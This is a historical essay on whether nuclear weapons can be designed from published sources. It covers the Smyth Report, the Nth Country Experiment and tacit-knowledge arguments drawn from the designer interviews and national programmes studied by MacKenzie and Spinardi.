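Much of the physics of the atomic bomb has been public since August 1945, and outsiders have several times worked out more than officials meant to release. In the best-known case, a secret American exercise of the 1960s, three young physicists designed a bomb from published sources. The exercise shows that a few able people can reach a credible design on paper. People often cite it as proof that know-how is no obstacle, but its rules left out most of the work done at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

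### The Smyth Report and its readers

The American government released its own history of the Manhattan Project on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The book, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, is usually called the Smyth Report. A public edition followed in September, and according to Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, all 60,000 copies sold on the first day. Translations appeared in Russian and several other languages.

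Smyth wanted to inform scientists and engineers, who could then explain the bomb to other citizens. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report to set the limit on what its former staff could say, and his foreword threatened anyone who said more with penalties under the Espionage Act. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces the cuts through Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer. Smyth had to remove the ordnance work, which included most of the bomb design. He also had to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because Groves thought the average scientist could hardly do such work without materials they couldn't get. Basic nuclear physics could stay, and Hanford got two paragraphs. For years afterwards, chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters about being left out.

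The preface to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* warned readers that secrecy had affected both the detail and the general emphasis. Graham calls the result misinformation because it left readers thinking that physicists had built the bomb almost alone. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, replied that the report was accurate and that other countries found it useful but had to fill in the details themselves. The report was accurate, but it did leave the impression Graham describes. It helped a would-be designer most with physics, the subject in which a good physicist needed the least help.

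Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania soon went beyond what the Smyth Report disclosed, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They had worked on radar during the war and had no inside knowledge of the bomb project. In the autumn of 1945 they gave each other seminars based on the report and the pre-war literature, and early in 1946 they sent the collected notes to a publisher. One chapter gave a simplified description of implosion, the principle of the Nagasaki bomb, which the Smyth Report had omitted and which stayed secret until 1951. When an official accused them of having seen secret reports, William Stephens, who led the group, answered that "implosion" was a common technical term found in the dictionary. The group agreed to drop the passage, and the book came out in 1948.

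William Parsons, who had been central to the ordnance work at Los Alamos, suspected that the group had tried out its guesses on former Los Alamos physicists and learned from their reactions which ones were right. Whether or not he was right, outsiders lack a way to tell a correct guess from a wrong one. Censors, in turn, risked confirming correct guesses by objecting to them. Norris Bradbury, then director of Los Alamos, warned that they could hardly ask for specific deletions without giving the secret away.

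### The hydrogen bomb article and the student designs

In 1979 the freelance journalist Howard Morland used interviews and unclassified literature to write an article on "the H-bomb secret" for *The Progressive*, an American political magazine. The government sued to stop its publication, and on 28 March Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* counts this among the few times an American court has blocked publication of a story. The government later dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article that November.

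In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the judge, Warren (1979), wrote that Morland's article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a hydrogen bomb also required a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists and technicians. He worried that the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid blind alleys. As an example, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also thought Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions, so the same facts might have been of little use to a less capable reader.

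Published sources can also repeat each other's errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Twenty Years After* (1999) describes Morland's article as broad and conceptual, with some errors. In 1999 a congressional committee printed a drawing of a modern American warhead that added little to what Morland had published and repeated at least one of his errors. Sam Cohen, a former weapons designer, thought the drawing would be extremely useful to Pakistan or India. Allen Thomson, a former CIA scientist, pointed out that it left out crucial features. A newcomer with only published sources would have had trouble knowing whom to believe.

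In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a term paper on bomb design from public sources, and the press called him "the A-Bomb Kid". According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, he needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. There were also reports of a comparable design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, as early as 1946, of a high-school physics teacher who had calculated the size of an atomic bomb from the Smyth Report. Nobody built any of these, so whether they would have worked remained a matter of opinion. Phillips did not rely only on published sources. Charlie Bell, another Princeton graduate, recalls in a letter about Graham's article that Phillips said he had settled one practical question by telephoning a manager at DuPont.

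### The Nth Country Experiment

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, the second American weapons laboratory, ran a far more careful trial from May 1964 to April 1967, called the Nth Country Experiment after the forecasters' term. The organisers wanted to find out whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. The yield had to be "militarily significant", which they defined only as enough that having a small number of the weapons would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

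They chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their fields were beta decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium. None had training in how fluids behave under shock or in the theory of how neutrons spread through matter. The biographical notes in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) show how little they knew. Dobson had never regularly attended a course in nuclear physics and remembered an exhibit that modelled a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden said that all he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one.

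At a later briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same. James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the technical correspondence, suggested not. The laboratory selected its postdoctoral staff strictly, and he ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

The team could read anything unclassified. They thought the physicists at wartime Los Alamos had been more experienced and better motivated, but the team knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. One source was the National Planning Association's 1960 study, which the team later judged to have reflected the first of three levels of understanding that they themselves went through.

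At the second level, in December 1965, they had a complete early design. By then they had decided that further calculations were essential, and they expected to finish in a month or two. The work lasted most of another year and took them to a level of understanding they had not known existed. They wrote that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long the work would take. The project took about three person-years, nearly half of which went on the final report and other documentation.

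On 10 April 1967 the laboratory's staff worked out what would have happened if the bomb had been tested, and told the team to assume that a test had taken place. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, had reviewed the design with computer programs that the team did not have. Their results disagreed with some of the team's figures, and they thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. But the overall verdict was favourable. Dobson recalled decades later, in an interview summarised by the National Security Archive, that Frank said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

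That account can't be quite right about when the two men learned this. It has them touring government agencies without knowing whether their bomb worked, and finding out only after their last briefing. But Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) record in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that the team received the test results before answering the laboratory's follow-up questions, some of which were already part of the briefing.

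In 1967 the laboratory treated only two facts as unclassified: the team had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Much of the history has since become public, but the Department of Energy still withholds most of the design, the technical appendices, the main conclusions and the list of publications the team used. Outsiders therefore have to take the team's success largely on trust.

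### What the experiment left out

The physicists were instructed to assume that any material could be made in any shape, to keep manufacture and procurement out of the exercise. The organisers also excluded the production of fissile material. The team produced drawings and calculations, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but nobody built the device. The three men wrote that it was clearly outside the scope of their part to judge how hard it would be for a real country to develop nuclear explosives.

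The laboratory estimated that the next stage would require a plant to make the plutonium, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and a separate complex with a staff of about 400 to make five to ten weapons a year. One Livermore specialist thought chemical engineers would have no trouble designing and running a plant for the weapon's special materials, but the experiment didn't test this.

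Popular accounts often leave out these limits. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) by claiming that three novices could design a "working atom bomb". Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. The exercise took both the material and the manufacturing for granted, so it can't show which is harder, though there are good independent reasons to think fissile material is the main obstacle.

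### Did the laboratory give too much help?

The physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory. When they wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they described it in writing and a committee of senior staff sent back a result. The committee stood in for the support groups that a real country would have. Frank and his colleagues knew this arrangement might leak information, so they allowed no discussion in person, where a raised eyebrow could give something away. The committee also volunteered nothing, and Frank compared it to a New Englander who, asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the traveller is heading the wrong way.

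The physicists recorded possible leaks with some care. Dobson cut off a colleague who had started to tell him about thermonuclear weapons, and Selden left his office when he heard the word "detonation" through the wall. They could not avoid some hints. When a secretary rushed to collect notices of a talk that had gone out before clearance, the team concluded that the talk's subject mattered to the laboratory. They also speculated about a paperweight on someone's desk, and admitted that they had probably done so only because they found it at Livermore. None of these hints looks decisive, but a newcomer working elsewhere would not have had them.

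The committee's replies are a bigger problem. Its members may have relied only on techniques in the open literature, as they were supposed to, but a result from an experienced weapons laboratory is more reliable than the same number from a beginner's first attempt. A real newcomer would have to build the instruments, get the experiment to work and decide whether a strange reading came from a bad design or a bad measurement. The Livermore team had to do none of this. The 1967 chronology describes one of its explosives tests as hypothetical, so that answer came from the staff's knowledge of what such a test would show. The team received the kind of confirmation that Parsons suspected the Pennsylvania group of seeking, though only for questions it had thought of itself.

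Other features of the experiment made the task harder than it would be for a real programme. The physicists wasted time wording requests and interpreting replies, and at first they put off some questions for fear of looking foolish. They worked mostly part-time and had no wider group of colleagues to argue with, so they lacked what Frank called a "vital feedback process". They also chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more appealing problem. Eby and Germain remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

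The laboratory probably did not hand over the design. The team had to know what to ask, and Dobson and colleagues thought that finding the right questions was a major part of the problem, much as Judge Warren later said of Morland. The laboratory did supply competent experimental work on demand. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this mattered, because the laboratory issued the full correspondence as a separate secret report.

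### Why Los Alamos outgrew its plan

The physicists who planned Los Alamos also underestimated the job. In May 1942 Oppenheimer wrote that three experienced men, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plan for the laboratory, which called for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged it only a little. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, compared with the 43 people in Manley's plan.

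The physicists had reasons for their optimism. They already had the basic idea of the bomb, and a fair notion of how powerful it would be, when Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits in April 1943. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining the project, because he thought the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium.

Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of at Hanford. Much of the rest came from tasks that had looked like routine engineering. The planners had expected the military to supply a suitable gun for the simpler type of bomb, but no existing gun met their requirements, so the laboratory had to design and test most of the gun itself. Then, in the first half of 1944, they found that plutonium from reactors differed from the tiny samples they had studied earlier. The difference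 ruled out the plutonium weapon they had planned, and Oppenheimer had to be talked out of resigning.

The alternative, implosion, took them into fields they knew less well. The theory was more about how materials flow under shock than about nuclear physics, and the British specialist Geoffrey Taylor supplied much of the practical knowledge. Groups of women, many married to the scientists, worked through the arithmetic on mechanical calculators for weeks. Experiments didn't always match the predictions. Nobody had needed such precise explosives before, and plutonium proved harder to work with than uranium. The laboratory took on so many engineers, chemists, metallurgists and explosives specialists that it stopped resembling a university physics department.

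A later country would not necessarily need 3,000 people. Los Alamos was in a hurry, worked on more than one design and had to discover things that others could later read. Oppenheimer's guess covered only the theory, and the Livermore result suggests it was close, at least for people with a 1960s library. The mistake was to assume that the rest of the work would add little.

Groves had cut much of that additional work from the Smyth Report, and the rules at Livermore also excluded most of it. Carrigan writes that most of the explicit knowledge is now available, but that states still have to recruit or train people to do the work. Later designers' accounts and the records of other national programmes are better evidence of how much those people can learn from documents than the Livermore exercise, which produced only a paper design.

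## What is the evidence that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge?

The evidence comes mainly from experienced weapons designers' accounts of their own judgement, and from the trouble that national programmes had in building a bomb even when they had someone else's drawings. This is good evidence that documents alone don't produce a weapon. The case that the missing skill has to come from people who already have it is weaker, because the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without such people.

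### From bicycles to lasers

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that we know things we cannot tell, and that this is most obvious with skills. He knew how to ride a bicycle and swim, but he could not say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. He thought much the same was true of science. According to *Knowledge, tacit* (Delaney, 1998), Polanyi objected to the view of science as a body of fully explicit statements because that view could not account for discovery and growth.

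Polanyi also had a political motive, described in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article for the CIA's journal. He feared that states would take control of science, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done, and as some British scientists wanted their own government to do. If scientific skill was too personal for a state to possess, only working scientists could manage science. States have since run enormous scientific projects, including every nuclear weapons programme, which counts against his political conclusion, but his observation about skill doesn't depend on that conclusion.

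In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied such skills by following the spread of a new kind of gas laser between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later went to the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was small, its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and it was easy to tell whether it worked. Anybody who had already built the simple version could make another in a few days.

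Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved someone moving to the other laboratory for a longer stay. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times. Another group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

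In a later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what went missing. A scientist who had seen a working laser would build a complicated metal frame to hold a large capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires should be. Someone who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work.

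Scientists at the successful laboratories often could not have supplied the missing details because they didn't know which ones mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such machining impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

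Collins warned that his field was probably untypical, because it was so new that hardly anyone had learned the skills as a student, and because it was experimental, so the skills showed up in visible objects. He also found that scientists concealed a good deal. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always contained enough to show that you had done something and never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. So some of what the papers lacked was knowledge that the scientists could have written down but chose to withhold. Collins also allowed that a good laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and noted that a British and a French laboratory had built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

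### Inferring a skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge isn't written down, so researchers have to infer it. They can ask experts whether written rules are enough for their work, but experts may not know what they rely on, and few are inclined to say they could be replaced. Researchers can also look at what happens when capable people try to reproduce something from documents. If they fail or take very long, the documents probably lacked something. But people also fail because they lack money, materials or equipment, or because the author left out a fact that could easily have been written down.

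A clean test would need a team with complete documents, enough money and material, and no contact with the original builders. No nuclear weapons programme is known to have met all these conditions.

Even a seemingly clear case of tacit knowledge can be hard to classify. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information and all the materials they needed to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, yet many of the machines destroyed themselves. After losing probably weeks of work, the engineers traced the fault to the way technicians handled the parts during assembly. Carrigan presents this as tacit knowledge, and her definition is broad enough to include it. But once the engineers had found the cause, they could state the remedy in one short sentence, which anyone could send to another country by post. Much of the disagreement about nuclear weapons is about whether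 the missing knowledge is more like that remedy or more like riding a bicycle, a skill that can't be passed on in writing.

### What the designers said

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, the sociologists whose definitions Carrigan uses, tried both methods on nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing the weapons and could be lost if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Their evidence came from wartime Los Alamos, interviews with laboratory staff and the programmes of other countries. A version of the article is chapter 10 of MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*.

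Two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories between 1989 and 1991, most of them from Los Alamos and Livermore and two from the British laboratory at Aldermaston. Some were designers, and others specialized in the computing that supported design. The sociologists did not have or seek security clearance, so they asked how people designed weapons but not about particular weapons. They started with staff who were well known outside the laboratories and found others through recommendations. They acknowledged that this produced a sample with too many senior people, and that they could not ask everyone the same questions.

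American weapons designers still relied on judgement in the late 1980s, even though they had computer programs, which they called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines. Nobody in the laboratories disputed the physics behind the codes, but the designers said that they could not predict what a weapon would do from basic physics alone. One said that the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50. All the codes contained approximations, and designers had to adjust some values to fit the results of earlier nuclear tests because theory did not supply them. They did not use a new code until it could reproduce those results. They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released in the test came within 25 per cent of it. They could not always explain why a result fell well short of the prediction, or why a code gave the right answer.

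Nuclear tests gave designers limited information about what happened inside a weapon. The explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and a bomb with instruments where designers most wanted measurements would not work. Designers therefore mostly learned the combined result of all the processes in the explosion, and several different models could fit the same result. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were meant to investigate the physics or the models rather than directly test a weapon design.

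The designers filled these gaps with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and whether age, temperature or a change in the factory would affect a weapon. One of them had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but found it "too dynamic". Several described their work as an art. They said a new designer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers by one estimate and about seventy by another. The number had peaked at around eighty in about 1976. Dennis later put it at fifty at the height of the Cold War, which is too low.

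Much of this judgement was collective. Younger designers took their results to senior ones for review, and every design passed review by many colleagues before it went into production. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule.

Manufacturing raised similar problems. A weapon had thousands of parts, some of which inevitably got nicked or scratched, and discarding every damaged part would have cost far too much. The factories asked the laboratories about the damage, and designers decided whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. Plant workers had also learned to make up for gaps in the documentation. Livermore admitted in a 1987 report to Congress that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that someone could reproduce a weapon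 from it.

This evidence is persuasive for the weapons that the interviewees worked on, which were compact, highly refined and, in the designers' phrase, "near the cliff", meaning that a small change could ruin their performance. It is less conclusive for a first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physics of larger and simpler weapons is more forgiving, and that the need for judgement there is open to dispute. The interviews can't show how hard it would be for a new country to begin, so MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how earlier newcomers had fared.

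### The newcomers

If published physics and good drawings were enough, a state with fissile material should be able to copy an existing bomb fairly easily. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if tacit knowledge matters, the state has to recreate that knowledge, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier than it was the first time. The copy may also differ from the original.

The table uses their dates, except for Pakistan's 1998 test, which came after they wrote. It leaves out Israel, whose dates are too uncertain, and North Korea, which they did not cover.

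| State | Programme began | First test | Years to first test | Known help with design | Years from first test to hydrogen bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists at Los Alamos | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen American documents | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Over 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known | 8 |
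| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Scraps of Soviet data | 3 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Uncertain | n/a |
| South Africa | 1971 | None known; first weapon 1979 | 8 to first weapon | Uncertain | n/a |
| Pakistan | About 1974 | 1998 | Test came years after first weapon | Reported Chinese design | n/a |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. The Soviet Union had a small project during the war, and British scientists were studying the bomb in 1940, so both programmes would look slower if timed from their first research.

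#### Livermore

One of the best-known failures involved Livermore, a US weapons laboratory that opened in September 1952. Few of its staff had ever designed a nuclear weapon. Its core was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, about half of them physicists with recent doctorates. Staff with the right clearance could see any diagram or data from Los Alamos, but poor relations between the two laboratories made it harder to work together in person.

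Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, were fizzles, releasing far less energy than intended. After one of them, the tower that had held the device was still standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, a year later, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

Dennis presents Livermore's failures as a case of competent people who had all the secret documents and still could not make a weapon. He mentions, but gives little weight to, the fact that they were not trying to make the weapon described in those documents. They had decided to do things differently from Los Alamos and chose an unfamiliar material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the failures partly to that decision. Experienced designers might have foreseen the trouble, but Livermore's failures don't show whether a faithful copy would have worked.

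#### The Soviet and British copies

The Soviet programme is a better test, because it had documents from Los Alamos but nobody who had worked there. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a fairly detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. In the second half of 1945 these reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They had already started their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

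The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, a little longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton had to justify asking for seventy people to staff the new design centre, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Most of the difficulty was in engineering. The scientists had so little experience of production that by 1948 General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, had come in to take charge of it. Participants said that the finished bomb was very close to the American one, with minor differences that the historian David Holloway could not get them to specify.

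Khariton's testimony is relevant, but he had an obvious reason to stress the work of his own scientists over that of the spies. Even a team with complete stolen drawings would want to repeat the calculations, because a mistake or a planted error could waste years of plutonium production. The repeated work therefore shows that the Soviet scientists were unwilling to build straight from the papers, but not whether the papers lacked anything that Fuchs could not have written down. Together with the Smyth Report, the papers did give the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

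Britain had knowledge of the design and more than twenty people from its wartime mission who had worked in various parts of Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind when the Americans ended the collaboration in 1946, but they put together a working manual from memory and hoped it would spare them from repeating most of the work done there. Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had left him with an outstanding memory of the work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers with him.

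The manual was clear about the bomb's components and principle but patchy about how to make things. The mission's members had not worked on every part of the project, and the British had to learn for themselves how to produce several materials and parts that Los Alamos already knew how to make. The first plan, in November 1944, was for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, covering both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working only on weapons. The official history by Margaret Gowing and Lorna Arnold describes the last year as "a frantic race against time".

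MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the British found they could not duplicate the American bomb, but their own account suggests that the main change to the design came from a new requirement. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon, so they wanted to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried that doing so might set off an accidental chain reaction, and in September 1950 the head of the project, William Penney, reluctantly altered the design. (Dennis gets this backwards for the plutonium bomb, describing assembly in flight as an American wartime practice that the British struggled with.) Even a team that knew every detail of the American bomb would have had to change it to meet this requirement.

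The British and Soviet programmes are hard to reconcile with the view that personal contact was decisive. Britain took five years with more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, including the spy himself, while the Soviet Union took four with only the spy's papers. This is probably because Stalin gave the bomb enormous priority, whereas the British programme had fewer resources for making fissile material and had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff. But if money and priority could outweigh that experience, the length of a programme is a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge it lacked.

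#### France, China and Pakistan

Some French scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but on fissile material rather than the weapon. The French government committed to building a bomb in 1954 and set up two research centres the following year. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that the French copied anyone. By 1957 more than 750 people were working on the project, not counting those who made plutonium, and the number tripled within two years. Two members of the programme later wrote that the atomic bomb is largely an engineering problem.

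In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a prototype bomb, but it went back on the promise and withdrew its experts in 1960. It did supply a reactor, hand over plans for an enrichment plant and train thousands of nuclear engineers, but its specialists revealed very little about weapons. Their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", although two of them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read. As far as the record shows, nobody in the Chinese programme had ever worked on a Soviet or Western bomb. The effort took about nine years and several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. The reported problems with the weapon were mostly practical and broadly similar to those of earlier programmes.

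These two programmes confirm that building a bomb from general knowledge is a large job, but they also show that a state can do it without a teacher.

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb, reportedly a missile warhead that China had successfully tested in 1966. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the analysts David Albright and Mark Hibbs, who wrote that Pakistan still took several years to master the weapon's implosion system. One official reportedly compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't mean you can bake the cake at the first attempt. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but he thinks the gift sped Pakistan up very little.

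If all of this is true, Pakistan had a proven design and the material to build it, and still needed years of work. That would be close to a clean test of whether weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. But the account comes from officials and newspapers, and one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's own sources questioned it. Nobody can measure the delay without a reliable date for Pakistan's first usable weapon. It is also unclear how much Chinese engineers explained in person.

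### Does the inference hold?

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raise most of the objections to their argument, including that first tests nearly always worked. Every state that tested a bomb between 1949 and 1974 seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, and an informant told them that rumours of an earlier Indian failure were false. The clear exception, North Korea's very small explosion in 2006, came after they wrote. If the necessary skill were local and hard to acquire, more first tests should have failed. They concede that this counts against a strong version of their view.

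Part of the answer is that fissile material cost so much that nobody was tempted to save money on design, and states worked hard to ensure that the first explosion would succeed. On this view, the teams acquired their skill before the test, through long practice with parts and materials.

This answer is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the interviews. The American designers said they had formed their judgement over years of comparing predictions with nuclear tests. The people who built the first Soviet, French and Chinese bombs had no tests of their own to learn from, so any unwritten skill a first bomb requires can't be mainly the kind the designers described. It is more likely to be skill in handling metals, explosives and electronics, much of which engineers can learn outside a weapons programme. Khariton, for instance, had worked on conventional explosives during the war.

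That would also explain a pattern that Carrigan noticed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would go to work for would-be nuclear states, but no mass exodus followed. Successful programmes have almost always relied on their own citizens. In the early years, governments sent some of these people abroad, often to train in civilian nuclear work, and brought them home to teach others. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. These governments evidently valued general nuclear experience, and most succeeded without hiring a foreign bomb designer.

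Apart from the difference in priority between Moscow and London, the durations are hard to interpret because every national programme in the table had to make its fissile material while it designed the bomb. A state that waited four years for plutonium could have spent all four on the design without delaying the bomb. Only Livermore could draw on an existing stock. The authors accept this and say that nobody can infer from the record how many months or years it takes to design a bomb. The Manhattan Project was also unusually fast, so another country could easily take longer than three years for reasons unrelated to skill.

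Many of the designers interviewed had a stake in the answer. The laboratories were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, and one of their main arguments was that computer codes could not replace experience. The 1987 report to Congress on the gaps in the documentation was part of that effort. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. Nor did the computer specialists argue that programs were enough, although they might have gained from saying so, and some of them gave good reasons why programs were not. This reply is fairly strong, because people who disagreed about whether to go on testing still agreed about how designers worked.

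The evidence for tacit knowledge is weaker for the hydrogen bomb. Of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, only France took longer than the Americans' seven years. The Soviet Union, Britain and China were faster, though some historians dispute whether the first Soviet and British devices should count. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step, and designers were more confident that written physics covered it. But the Americans took seven years partly because of political opposition and doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible at all. The later countries knew that it was, which is valuable information that takes no skill to pass on.

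MacKenzie and Spinardi cannot rule out that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that was available in other fields' textbooks. A metallurgist or an explosives engineer might have looked up what a nuclear physicist had to discover. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical evidence suggests otherwise, but they call this conclusion tentative because historians of the bomb had not been asking the question.

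They conclude that no single piece of their evidence is compelling, but that together the pieces show an important role for tacit knowledge. That seems right in the sense that no state is known to have gone from documents to a bomb without a long practical effort by a large staff. It would be an overstatement to say that the skill must pass from one person to another, as the laser builders' skill usually did. The difference may be mostly due to circumstances. A British physicist with a laser that didn't work could telephone a colleague who had a working one, so he had little reason to spend years rediscovering the trick, whereas Soviet and Chinese designers had no such colleague to call.

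### How much difference it makes

Dennis similarly thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a secret weapons programme. He expects it to cause more early failures, raise costs and delay the programme, and calls it a "show slower". The delay is useful to governments that want to prevent the spread of weapons, because it leaves time for diplomacy and economic pressure.

His bomb histories come largely from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement is a second opinion on the same evidence. He adds a parallel from the 1930s. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence and his group published many papers about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

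Dennis also considers states that tried to make up for missing tacit knowledge by buying help from abroad. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and notes that the country would have relied on its supplier for every skill involved. He writes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialised part of the work, which would make Iran an exception to Carrigan's rule.

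He does not estimate how long the delay lasts, and the reported cases vary too much to average. Iran's engineers lost perhaps a few weeks to their centrifuge problem, while Pakistan's are said to have spent several years on a bomb whose design they already had.

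## Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi described the belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented as deeply entrenched and largely wrong. People who doubt that disarmament can work often argue that even if governments dismantled every warhead, the knowledge of how to make them would survive, and any government could use it again.

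A country loses some of its ability to make nuclear weapons when it stops making them, as has happened in parts of the American programme since the Cold War. But problems with money, buildings and management account for much of the trouble the United States has had in starting again. The skills most likely to disappear are those needed for refined modern warheads, and a crude bomb, which depends less on them, would still be dangerous in a disarmed world.

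### The argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi use "uninvention" to mean the loss of so much working skill that a state would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it. They accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But they argue that part of the skill is tacit and exists only in people. If those people stopped work and trained no successors, that skill would be lost when they died, and the documents they left behind would not be enough to recover it. After a long enough pause, a state that wanted the weapon would have to learn to build it in much the same way as the first time.

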